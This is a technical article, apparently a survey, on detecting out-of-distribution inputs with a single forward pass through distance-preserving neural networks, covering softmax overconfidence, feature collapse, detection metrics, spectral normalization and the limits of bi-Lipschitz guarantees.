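# Detecting unfamiliar inputs in one forward pass with distance-preserving neural networks

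## Why classifiers are confident on unfamiliar inputs, and how detection is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different source than the model's training data. For example, a classifier that sorts photographs of moles into benign and malignant may receive a photograph of a carpet. It has no category for carpets, so it divides a total probability of one between benign and malignant. It may assign nearly all of that probability to one class, just as it would for a clear picture of a mole.

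Researchers have mostly dealt with this by running several neural networks on the same input, or one network several times, and treating disagreement among the outputs as a warning. Single-pass methods try to get that warning by running one network once. The methods described here constrain the network's layers to roughly preserve distances between inputs, and measure how far a new input lies from the training data.

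### From input to confidence

The feature extractor of a classifier comprises all its layers except the last. It turns an input $x$ (for a picture, the list of its pixel values) into a vector of numbers, the features $h(x)$. A linear output layer then computes one score per class, the logit $z_k = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$, with weights $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$ that come out of training. Last, the softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

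$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The largest of these numbers is the classifier's confidence.

With two classes, A and B, the probability of A is $1/(1+e^{-(z_A - z_B)})$, so only the difference between the logits matters. That difference is proportional to the features' distance from the decision boundary, where the two logits are equal. Suppose there are two features, with $w_A = (1, 0)$, $w_B = (-1, 0)$ and no offsets. Then $z_A - z_B = 2h_1$, and the boundary is the vertical axis. Suppose also that the training data for A cluster around (1.5, 0) and those for B around (−1.5, 0).

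| Features | Distance from boundary | Distance from nearest class centre | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 0 | 0.953 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.550 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 8.5 | 0.999999998 |
| (1.5, 40) | 1.5 | 40 | 0.953 |

The classifier does not use distance from the training data to calculate its confidence. The point (10, 0) is far from all the training data, yet it gets more confidence than any typical training example. The point (1.5, 40) is even farther away and gets exactly the same confidence as a typical member of class A, because moving parallel to the boundary does not change the logits.

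*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a version of this for whole networks, not just the last layer. It covers networks built with ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, $Vx + a$. Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$ moves it along a straight line. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot re-enter it, so after finitely many crossings the input stays in one region. From there on the logits are $\alpha Vx + a$. Each logit changes at its own constant rate as $\alpha$ grows, so the one with the highest rate pulls away from the rest and the softmax confidence tends to 1. The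 result holds for almost every direction of $x$, provided the rows of $V$ differ from one another, which is a very weak condition.

Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence that divides all the logits by a constant, does not help here because the logits still grow without limit, only more slowly. A radial basis function (RBF) network avoids this problem. Each of its logits is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training points, and each bump fades as $e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2}$ with the distance from its centre $x_l$. Far from every centre, all the logits approach zero and the softmax output approaches an even split over the classes.

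The theorem concerns inputs scaled towards infinity, so it doesn't directly apply to photographs, whose pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their experiments partly address it. Using a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they scaled up random noise until the confidence reached 99.9%, which took a median factor of 8.1. When they then forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, 99.9% of them still got a confidence above 95%. The same network had a mean confidence of 0.949 on CIFAR-10's own test images and 0.800 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers that contains none of its ten classes. Confidence was therefore lower on the unfamiliar pictures, but still far too high for a network that had no correct answer available.

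### Unfamiliar, ambiguous, or both

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data, while an in-distribution input comes from the same source. Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, require the OOD distribution to be "substantially different" from the training distribution, but how much difference is substantial depends on the application.

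Researchers loosely divide out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs into near and far. Near-OOD inputs resemble the training data and differ mainly in what they depict, while far-OOD inputs look different altogether. Benchmark designers assign whole datasets to one group or the other. For classifiers of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) use the image sets SSB-hard and NINCO as near OOD and iNaturalist and Textures as far OOD in the benchmark study accompanying the software library *probly*. Near-OOD inputs are usually harder to detect. A network that Hein and colleagues trained on handwritten digits had a mean confidence of 0.821 on a test set that includes handwritten letters, 0.654 on pictures of clothing and 0.492 on grey versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

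A classifier can also have good reason to be unsure about a familiar input. For example, some handwritten threes look like eights. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity or noise in the data and which more data does not reduce. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data does reduce it. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to check a measure of epistemic uncertainty. It should be high while an input is new, and should drop once the input joins the training set and the model is updated. The paper adds that aleatoric uncertainty only has a meaning in-distribution. It describes how often each label would occur for a given input, and these frequencies are undefined for a picture of a carpet if the labels are "benign" and "malignant".

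Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the line between the two is partly a modelling choice. A blurred scan is irreducibly ambiguous if the model receives only the scan, but may not be if it also receives a blood test.

OOD detection needs a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but a softmax output mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The output is usually summarized by its entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes share it evenly. Mukhoti and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on Dirty-MNIST, a digit dataset they built with many deliberately ambiguous digits. Softmax entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones quite well, but pictures of clothing had entropies across the whole range, so no threshold could pick them out. They also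 trained five networks on the same data in a one-dimensional toy problem, and the entropy at an unfamiliar point could be low in one network and high in another. Softmax entropy is therefore close to arbitrary away from the training data, rather than consistently too low.

### Feature collapse

Measuring distance in feature space instead of using the softmax score detects OOD inputs only if the network maps them far from the training data. Both (10, 0) and (1.5, 40) in the table above are far away, so distance identifies them, but nothing guarantees that other OOD inputs will be.

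van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, gave the name feature collapse to the mapping of OOD inputs to the same features as in-distribution inputs. Once it has happened, no later step can undo it. If $h(x) = h(x')$, then every score computed from the features is the same for $x$ and $x'$, however clever the score.

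Ordinary training encourages this because the training loss depends only on the labels. In an example from the same paper, an input has two parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the label is the sign of $x_1$, occasionally flipped at random. The best possible classifier uses only $x_1$, so a feature extractor that drops $x_2$ loses no accuracy. It may even gain some, since it has one less source of noise to fit. But it also gives the input (1, 1000) the same features as (1, 0), even though 1000 is a thousand standard deviations from the mean of $x_2$ and far from anything in the training data.

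Whether the network is wrong to ignore $x_2$ depends on what $x_2$ represents. If it is a medical measurement, a doctor would want to know about it, but if it is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet, the network is right to ignore it. The training labels are the same in both cases, so the decision to preserve $x_2$ has to come from outside the data. Preserving it may also reduce accuracy, because the network must then represent changes that are irrelevant to the label. Every method that counters feature collapse involves a choice about whether to preserve such inputs, usually without evidence of which case applies.

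Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that classifiers can discard a large part of their input when an accidental correlation in the training data is enough to predict the labels. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) illustrate the result in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. They trained an unconstrained network to separate two round clouds of points in the plane and tracked where it sent a grid of unrelated points. The network squashed the whole plane onto a single line, and one marked point from an empty part of the plane ended up on top of the data of one class. This two-dimensional toy example doesn't show how often large image networks do the same.

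### Methods that need several passes

The older approach leaves the features unchanged and uses disagreement between networks to detect unfamiliar inputs. A deep ensemble is a set of networks, commonly five, that start from different random weights and learn the same task separately. At test time each network processes the input, and the ensemble averages their softmax outputs. The training data force the networks to agree on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones, where they ideally differ. Gillis and Trappenberg describe ensembles as the de facto gold standard in the field, but $M$ networks need $M$ times as much training, memory and computation per prediction as one.

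Monte Carlo dropout gets varied predictions from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that sets a random fraction of a layer's units to zero at every step, so that the units depend less on one another. Engineers normally switch it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on and runs the same input through the network repeatedly, each time with different units missing, and uses the spread of the outputs to measure uncertainty. This adds no computation to training, but a prediction needs a separate pass for each output sampled. The networks left after dropping units are also similar to one another, and according to Gillis and Trappenberg the method tends to understate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data.

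A Bayesian neural network treats the weights themselves as uncertain. It begins with a prior distribution over weights $w$, updates it on the training data $\mathcal{D}$ to a posterior $p(w \mid \mathcal{D})$, and predicts by averaging over every weight setting in proportion to its posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw$$

This integral can't be computed exactly for a network of useful size. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, typically an independent Gaussian for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples from a distribution closer to the true posterior but takes much more computation. Both methods usually average predictions over sampled weight settings, and each sample needs its own forward pass.

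All these methods end up with a collection of predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and their average $\bar p$. The entropy of the average, called the predictive entropy, then splits into two terms:

$$H[\bar p] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m] + I$$

The sum is the expected entropy, which measures how uncertain the individual predictions are on average and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder $I$ is the mutual information between the prediction and the weights. It measures how much the predictions differ from one another and represents epistemic uncertainty.

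Two predictions over two classes show how the split works. If both are (0.5, 0.5), their average has an entropy of 1 bit and so does each prediction, so the mutual information is zero. This is the result for an input that both predictions show as ambiguous. If they are (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), the average is again (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 1 bit, but each prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, which leaves 0.92 bits of mutual information. Gillis and Trappenberg report, as a known weakness of the split, that predictions that are diffuse but distinct get a low epistemic score. For example, (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) favour opposite classes, but their mutual information is only 0.12 bits.

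With a single prediction, the average is the prediction itself, so the mutual information is always zero. These methods therefore need several passes, and a single-pass method has to get its epistemic signal from something other than disagreement between predictions.

The members of an ensemble also do not always disagree on unfamiliar inputs. In the one-dimensional problem of Mukhoti and colleagues, the mutual information of the five networks was high only at unfamiliar points. But on the "two moons" problem, two interlocking crescents of points in a plane, the 2020 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues shows an ensemble that is uncertain along the decision boundary and certain nearly everywhere else, because its members extrapolate in much the same way. That paper proposes a rival method, and both problems are tiny, so neither result is strong evidence about images.

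### Scoring a detector

A detector assigns every input an uncertainty score. The standard test mixes in-distribution test inputs with out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and checks whether the OOD inputs score higher. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

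Suppose three in-distribution inputs score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three OOD inputs score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. There are nine pairs with one input from each group. The OOD inputs at 0.7 and 0.9 beat all three in-distribution inputs, which makes six wins. The one at 0.4 beats 0.1 and 0.3 and loses to 0.6. That is eight wins out of nine, and an AUROC of 0.89. (A tie would count as half a win.)

AUPR is the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots precision against recall at each threshold. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. One common way to compute the area is to rank the inputs from highest score to lowest and average the precision at each OOD input. For the six scores above, the precision is 1/1 at 0.9, 2/2 at 0.7 and 3/4 at 0.4, where the flagged inputs include the in-distribution one at 0.6. The average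 is 0.92.

If the test contains ten copies of every in-distribution input, the detector's scores stay the same, and so does AUROC, at 80 wins out of 90. But at a threshold of 0.4, the detector now flags ten in-distribution inputs along with the three OOD ones, so precision there is 3/13, and AUPR falls to 0.74. If the test instead contains ten copies of every OOD input and one copy of each in-distribution input, AUPR rises to 0.99. The AUPR of random guessing also changes, because it is roughly the share of OOD inputs in the test, which is one half in the original test and one eleventh after the first change. AUPR values from tests with different proportions of OOD inputs are therefore not comparable. AUPR also depends on which group counts as the one to detect.

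AUROC also has a limitation, because it averages over all thresholds and a working system has to use one. In Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, plain softmax confidence had a seemingly good AUROC of 0.850 against the house numbers, but a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. If 100 predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and 80 of them are right, while another 100 have a confidence of 0.6 and 60 are right, the gaps are 0.1 and 0 and the ECE is 0.05. The result depends somewhat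 on the choice of bins. ECE also requires correct labels, which a photograph of a carpet does not have, so researchers compute it on in-distribution inputs or on altered versions of them, such as blurred pictures. Postels and colleagues note that a detector could do well on OOD inputs independently of the classifier it is meant to protect, whereas calibration concerns that classifier's own mistakes. Good OOD detection therefore does not imply good calibration, or the reverse.

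### The shared recipe

Distance-preserving methods first constrain the feature extractor during training so that different inputs keep different features and small changes to an input cause only small changes in the features. They usually do this with a gradient penalty, or with spectral normalization in a network with residual connections. They then score a new input by its distance from the training data in feature space, or by the density of training data around it. Postels and colleagues classify methods in the field by how they do each step. For the second step, DUQ measures the distance to a centre for each class, DDU fits a bell-shaped density to each class, and SNGP and DUE replace the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training data.

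Mukhoti and colleagues argue that a distance-based score behaves as epistemic uncertainty should, because it is high for a new input far from the training data and falls once that input is added to the training data. Both the score and the constraint are necessary, because a softmax can still be confident on unfamiliar inputs, and an unconstrained network may map those inputs close to the training data, which removes the distance the score measures.

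The 2021 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues measures distances in feature space because distances between raw images mean little. Two photographs of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel. Yet the constraint ties distances between features back to distances between inputs. For spectral normalization, the input distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, and Postels and colleagues caution that a suitable distance is hard to choose for data with so many dimensions. The methods therefore depend on the features distorting input distances enough to separate the classes, but not so much that unfamiliar inputs get features like those of the training data.

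## What limits on layer stretching guarantee mathematically

A feature extractor $h$ roughly preserves distances if there are two positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$ such that every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$ satisfies

$$L_1\|x - x'\| \le \|h(x) - h(x')\| \le L_2\|x - x'\|$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is ordinary Euclidean length. Mathematicians call such a function bi-Lipschitz. The smallest $L_2$ that works is the function's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs.

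The left-hand inequality rules out feature collapse, and the right-hand one stops a tiny change in the input from causing a large jump in the features. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which introduced SNGP, argues that a network needs the first so that its features respond to meaningful changes and the second so that they don't respond to meaningless ones.

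Only the ratio $L_2/L_1$ matters, because multiplying all the features by 1,000 raises both constants a thousandfold but leaves the relative distances unchanged. Suppose a familiar test input is at distance $d$ from its nearest training input and an unfamiliar one is at distance $D$ from its nearest. The features of the familiar input are at most $L_2 d$ from those of some training input, and the features of the unfamiliar input are at least $L_1 D$ from those of every training input. The bounds therefore guarantee that the unfamiliar input is farther from the training data in feature space only if $D/d$ is greater than $L_2/L_1$.

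### Residual blocks

Most methods in this family get their bounds from residual connections. A residual block computes $x + g(x)$, where $g$ is a short stack of layers, so the input always passes through alongside whatever $g$ adds. Suppose $g$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $a$, with $a$ below 1. For two inputs, the outputs of the block differ by

$$(x - x') + (g(x) - g(x'))$$

The second bracket has length at most $a\|x-x'\|$. The length of a sum of two vectors is at most the sum of their lengths and at least the difference, so the distance between the outputs lies between $(1-a)\|x-x'\|$ and $(1+a)\|x-x'\|$. These bounds are the best possible, since $g(x) = -ax$ multiplies every distance by exactly $1-a$ and $g(x) = ax$ multiplies it by $1+a$.

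The factors multiply over a stack of blocks. The 28-layer Wide ResNet, an image classifier common in this literature, has 12 residual blocks, which gives these bounds:

| $a$ | Lower factor, $(1-a)^{12}$ | Upper factor, $(1+a)^{12}$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.00024 | 130 | 530,000 |
| 0.9 | $10^{-12}$ | about 2,200 | $2 \times 10^{15}$ |

The guarantee quickly becomes useless. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. If each number runs from 0 to 1, no two images are more than $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ apart. The smallest possible difference, one step out of 255 in one colour of one pixel, is 0.004. At $a = 0.5$, the guarantee ensures that an unfamiliar image looks more distant than a familiar image with that smallest difference only if the unfamiliar image is more than 2,000 away from the training data, which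 is impossible. So the guarantee covers only familiar images that are exact copies of training images. At $a = 0.9$, two images at a distance of 10 could have features only $10^{-11}$ apart. Standard 32-bit numbers near 1 are about $10^{-7}$ apart, so rounding could erase the difference.

These are worst cases, in which every block shrinks the same difference as much as it can. The difference grows if $g(x) - g(x')$ is at right angles to $x - x'$ in every block and as long as the limit allows. At $a = 0.5$, each block then stretches the difference by a factor of $\sqrt{1.25}$, and 12 blocks stretch it by a factor of 3.8. A real network may preserve distances much better than the bound guarantees, but the bound is not evidence that it does. There is also some reason to expect shrinkage, because drawing members of a class together lowers the training loss.

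### Spectral normalization

A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$ and adds an offset. The offset doesn't change distances, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which $W$ stretches any vector. This factor is the largest singular value of $W$, or its spectral norm. ReLU never increases distances, so the Lipschitz constant of a stack of linear layers and ReLUs is at most the product of the spectral norms.

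Spectral normalization keeps each norm under a chosen limit $c$. After every update of the weights, the training program does the following:

1. It takes a vector $v$ of length 1, left over from the previous update (or random at the start). It computes $Wv$ and scales the result to length 1 to get $u$, then computes $W^\top u$ and scales that to length 1 to get a new $v$. This is one round of power iteration. Each round turns $v$ further towards the direction that $W$ stretches most.
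2. It estimates the spectral norm as $\hat\sigma = \|Wv\|$.
3. If $\hat\sigma$ is greater than $c$, it multiplies $W$ by $c/\hat\sigma$. Otherwise it leaves $W$ alone.

One round per update is enough in practice, according to Liu and colleagues. The weights change little between updates, so the old $v$ is a good starting point.

The matrix $W = \mathrm{diag}(3, 1)$ triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. It stretches the starting vector $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ by a factor of 2.24, which is the first estimate of its norm. One round of power iteration raises the estimate to 2.98, and a second raises it to 2.9998. The estimate never exceeds the true norm, so the rescaled matrix can slightly exceed the limit. With the exact norm of 3 and a limit of $c = 0.9$, the program multiplies $W$ by 0.3 and gets $\mathrm{diag}(0.9, 0.3)$.

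In a residual block with $g(x) = -Wx$, the original matrix turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(-2x_1, 0)$, which erases the second coordinate. The rescaled matrix gives $(0.1x_1, 0.7x_2)$, which keeps both. If the block adds the rescaled matrix's output instead of subtracting it, the result is $(1.9x_1, 1.3x_2)$. All four factors from the rescaled matrix lie between 0.1 and 1.9, as the bound requires for $a = 0.9$.

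### Where practice departs from the theorem

The lower bound needs $a$ to be below 1, but the image networks in this literature usually break that condition. SNGP's appendix gives a limit of $c = 6$ for the Wide ResNet, and the 2021 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues uses 3 for DUE. Each block of that network contains two convolutions (layers that apply the same small filter at every position in the image), so $g$ can have a Lipschitz constant of up to $6^2 = 36$ or $3^2 = 9$, before counting other layers. A constant of 1 already allows complete collapse, because the block maps every input to zero when $g(x) = -x$. The upper bound still exists, but over 12 blocks it is about $7 \times 10^{18}$ for a limit of 6 and $10^{12}$ for a limit of 3.

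Both papers chose these limits to protect accuracy. A small $c$ forces $g$ towards zero, so the block can learn very little. Liu and colleagues recommend trying 0.9, 1, 2 and so on, and keeping the smallest value that doesn't hurt predictions. They acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover the looser limits, and say some other mechanism may preserve the distances.

The limit is also imprecise for convolutions. Van Amersfoort and colleagues can run power iteration exactly for fully connected layers and for filters one pixel wide. For larger filters, they use an approximation that gives a lower bound on the layer's norm, so the true norm can exceed $c$.

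Batch normalization can also stretch distances. For each channel (one of the parallel images that a layer produces), it subtracts the average, divides by the standard deviation $s$, and multiplies by a learned number $\gamma$, so it stretches distances within that channel by $|\gamma|/s$. Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured these factors in 15 Wide ResNets trained without spectral normalization. They were above 1 in 95% of channels and reached about 12. SNGP normalizes only the convolutions, so a convolution limited to 0.95 could still be next to a batch normalization layer that multiplies distances by 12. DUE applies the limit to batch normalization as well, by shrinking $\gamma$. This puts an upper bound on how much the whole network stretches distances, but with a limit of 3 there is still no lower bound.

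Some blocks don't have the form $x + g(x)$, so the proof for residual blocks doesn't apply to them. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that designers commonly put a convolution on the shortcut too when a block reduces the size of the image. The input then no longer passes through unchanged.

Text classifiers usually have another kind of layer, self-attention, which has no finite Lipschitz constant in its standard form. It represents each word by a vector and replaces that vector with a weighted average of all the words' vectors. The weights are a softmax of the inner products between vectors. Suppose three words have the one-number vectors 0, $t$ and $-t$, and the layer has no learned weight matrices. The first word's inner products are all zero, so its output is the plain average, 0. If its vector moves from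 0 to a tiny number $\varepsilon$, the average gives more weight to $t$ and the output becomes roughly $\varepsilon(1 + 2t^2)/3$. The layer stretches the change by a factor of 67 for $t = 10$ and 6,667 for $t = 100$. Limiting the size of the weight matrices slows this growth but doesn't stop it, so that limit alone does not bound the stretching. Transformers, the networks built from such layers, also rescale the vectors, which limits $t$.

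In their text experiments with BERT, a pretrained transformer, Liu and colleagues left self-attention unconstrained and applied spectral normalization, with $c = 0.95$, only to a single dense layer near the output. They found that BERT's pretrained features already preserved distances well and that further constraints could harm its predictions. Because that dense layer has no residual connection, spectral normalization limits how much it can stretch distances but not how much it can shrink them. The residual-block theorem comes closest to describing the small fully connected networks in these papers, such as those van Amersfoort and colleagues trained with a limit of 0.95 on two-dimensional toy data and on a medical dataset.

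### Fewer features than pixels

Even a perfectly enforced limit would not make the usual image classifiers bi-Lipschitz. The Wide ResNet turns the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image into 640 features, and Smith and colleagues prove that no function from $n$ dimensions to fewer than $n$ can be bi-Lipschitz. A bi-Lipschitz function must be continuous and give every input a different output. Brouwer's invariance of domain, a theorem in topology, shows that no function to fewer dimensions can do both. The theorem holds on any open region, however small, so it still applies when pixel values are limited to a fixed range.

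A height map is a simple case, which turns two coordinates into one number. Someone who follows a contour line changes position without changing height. Smith and colleagues use the same idea to construct pairs of images with nearly equal features. Around any image, at least 3,072 − 640 = 2,432 independent directions leave the 640 features unchanged, to a first approximation. A step of size $\varepsilon$ in one of these directions changes the features by order $\varepsilon^2$. Covering a total distance $C$ takes $C/\varepsilon$ steps, with the direction recalculated after each, so the features change by order $C\varepsilon$ in total. Smaller steps make this change arbitrarily small while the images stay about $C$ apart.

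One reply is that real images don't fill all 3,072 dimensions. Most combinations of pixel values look like noise, and photographs may lie near a set with far fewer dimensions. Liu and colleagues note that networks can approximately preserve distances even when they greatly reduce the dimension. For example, if all the data lie on the floor of a room, their third coordinate is zero, and a function that drops it preserves every distance between data points.

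This reply works for the training data but is much weaker for unfamiliar inputs. A point five metres above the floor loses its height and lands on a data point. An input may be unfamiliar because it lies off the set that contains the training data, and the reply doesn't cover that case. Covering it would require the further assumption that unfamiliar inputs also lie on some low-dimensional set and that the network preserves distances on both sets.

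### The argument from image frequencies

In another reply, Smith and colleagues ask whether the network preserves differences in the coarse structure of images, rather than all distances.

Any image is a sum of waves, where frequency zero is the average brightness, low frequencies describe gradual changes, and high frequencies describe fine detail. A convolution that halves the size of an image is equivalent to an ordinary convolution followed by dropping every second pixel in each direction. Dropping pixels can lose information, mainly fine detail. For example, the rows (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both become (1, 1). If the network blurs the rows first, the rapid wave becomes (0, 0) and stays distinct from the constant row, but it can no longer be told apart from a blank row. Blurring does keep the lower half of the frequencies intact.

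The question is then whether residual blocks preserve low-frequency differences up to the point where the network drops pixels. The argument has three steps:

1. A convolution multiplies each frequency by its own number and can't move content from one frequency to another. If its spectral norm is below 1, it shrinks the difference between two images at every frequency.
2. ReLU does mix frequencies, because it multiplies the image by a mask of ones and zeros, and this spreads the content of each wave over the others. Suppose the low frequencies contain more of the difference between two images than any other band of the same width. Smith and colleagues argue that spreading can then only lower their share, so ReLU can't increase the low-frequency difference.
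3. It follows that $g$ shrinks the low-frequency difference by some factor $L$ below 1. The same triangle inequality as before shows that $x + g(x)$ keeps at least a fraction $1 - L$ of it.

This extends to a whole network only if the low frequencies dominate the difference at every layer. The paper does not prove this, and says that a proof would probably need further restrictions on the network.

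A more basic problem is that the second step can fail even when its condition holds. Take two rows of four pixels, $x = (1, 1, 1, -0.9)$ and $y = (0, 0, 0, 0)$. (Pixel values inside a network can be negative.) Their difference has a magnitude of 2.1 at frequency zero and 1.9 at each of the other three frequencies, so the lowest frequency dominates. But ReLU turns $x$ into (1, 1, 1, 0), which raises the difference in average brightness from 0.525 to 0.75. Now let $g(x) = -0.7\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which has a Lipschitz constant of 0.7. The block turns $x$ into (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, −0.9), whose average is zero, and leaves $y$ at zero. The low-frequency difference has vanished, although under the theorem some fraction of it should survive. The outputs still differ in fine detail, which downsampling discards. The proof incorrectly equates the magnitude of a sum of waves with the sum of their magnitudes,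 which fails when waves cancel.

Support for the frequency explanation therefore has to come from the paper's experiments. Smith and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, and checked whether $g$ shrank the low-frequency distance between pairs of images. With limits below 1, $g$ did so for every pair at every block. The condition meant to explain this result, that low frequencies dominate, held much less often, in 66% of cases for the CIFAR-10 images themselves and as few as 17% in some layers.

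With limits above 1, some pairs failed. In the first block of the digit network, the share that passed was 69% for a limit of 3, 55% for a limit of 6, and 60% with no spectral normalization. Most failures occurred early in training and later disappeared, a pattern that remains unexplained. On CIFAR-10, every pair passed at every limit and also without spectral normalization, so the check can't explain any advantage spectral normalization might have for that network. Passing shows that some of the low-frequency difference survives the block, but not how much.

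A deliberate search for image changes that barely move the features gave less reassuring results. Smith and colleagues started from a CIFAR-10 image and repeatedly took small random steps, removing from each step the part that would move the features away from their original position. When the image had moved a distance of 4.47, the features had moved about 0.9 with limits below 1, and 0.67 without spectral normalization. Changes restricted to low frequencies moved the features less, by about 0.63 and 0.48 respectively, whereas they should have moved them more if coarse structure were better protected. Inserting a blurring filter after every block prevented the search from finding low-frequency changes that left the features nearly unchanged, but greatly reduced accuracy.

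The frequency argument also leaves out the last step of a standard Wide ResNet, which averages each channel over all positions to get the 640 features and so keeps only frequency zero. The paper's calculation for a network that halves the image's resolution twice assumes that frequencies up to a quarter of the maximum remain, which is true only before the averaging.

### Networks with exact guarantees

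To satisfy the theorem, a designer can keep every limit below 1 and never reduce the dimension. Smith and colleagues credit Behrmann and colleagues (2019) with the first practical networks of this kind, called invertible residual networks. Their inputs can be recovered from their outputs. For a block with output $y = x + g(x)$, we can find $x$ by starting with the guess $x_0 = y$ and repeatedly computing $x_{k+1} = y - g(x_k)$. Each round multiplies the error by at most the block's limit $a$, so ten rounds at $a = 0.5$ reduce it at least a thousandfold.

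The bounds for these networks are the ones in the table above, so a network can be invertible and still shrink some differences almost to zero. An appendix to Smith and colleagues' paper incorrectly gives a better lower factor of $1/(1+a)$ per block. At $a = 0.5$ that factor would be 0.67, but a block $x + g(x)$ with $g(x) = -x/2$ halves every distance. Van Amersfoort and colleagues rejected reversible networks for DUE because they need considerably more memory and can be hard to train.

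These networks also can't represent some simple functions. With one input and one output, each block has a slope of at least $1-a$, so it always increases. A chain of increasing functions also increases, so no number of blocks can produce $-x$.

Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, set the bounds for a whole network instead of for each layer. They begin with a network $G(y)$ whose output is a convex function of its input, meaning that its graph curves upwards or is straight. They add a quadratic term to get $F(y) = G(y) + \|y\|^2/(2\beta)$, and define the output for an input $x$ as

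$$f(x) = y^*(x) + \alpha x, \qquad y^*(x) = \arg\max_y \{ y \cdot x - F(y)\}$$

This function never stretches distances by more than $\alpha + \beta$ or shrinks them below a factor of $\alpha$. At the maximum, $x$ equals the gradient of $F$ at $y^*$. Because of the quadratic term, two inputs $x$ and $x'$ with maximizers $y$ and $y'$ satisfy

$$(y - y')\cdot(x - x') \ge \frac{1}{\beta}\|y - y'\|^2$$

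The left side is at most $\|y-y'\|\,\|x-x'\|$, so $\|y-y'\|$ is at most $\beta\|x-x'\|$. Adding $\alpha x$ raises the upper factor to $\alpha + \beta$. The left side is also never negative, so $y-y'$ has no component opposite to $x-x'$ and can't cancel any of $\alpha(x-x')$. This gives the lower factor of $\alpha$.

For example, with a single input, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 4$, the slope of $f$ always lies between 2 and 6. If $G$ is zero, then $y^* = 4x$ and $f(x) = 6x$. If $G$ is very strongly curved, $y^*$ hardly changes with $x$, and $f(x)$ is close to $2x$.

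Setting the bounds directly also makes them tighter. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi trained networks to fit a function with a sudden jump, which a network fits best by being as steep as its limit allows. At a limit of 50, their network reached 99.9% of the permitted steepness, while one with spectral normalization reached 32.5%. A layer-by-layer limit is therefore often much stricter than its nominal value, because the layers rarely all stretch the same direction.

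The construction requires the network to solve an optimization problem for every input. If it stops after a finite number of steps, stretching has a proven bound, but the evidence that shrinking behaves similarly is only experimental. A single unit of this kind can represent only gradients of convex functions, which excludes $-x$ and rotations. Stacking several units removes that restriction but loosens the bounds again.

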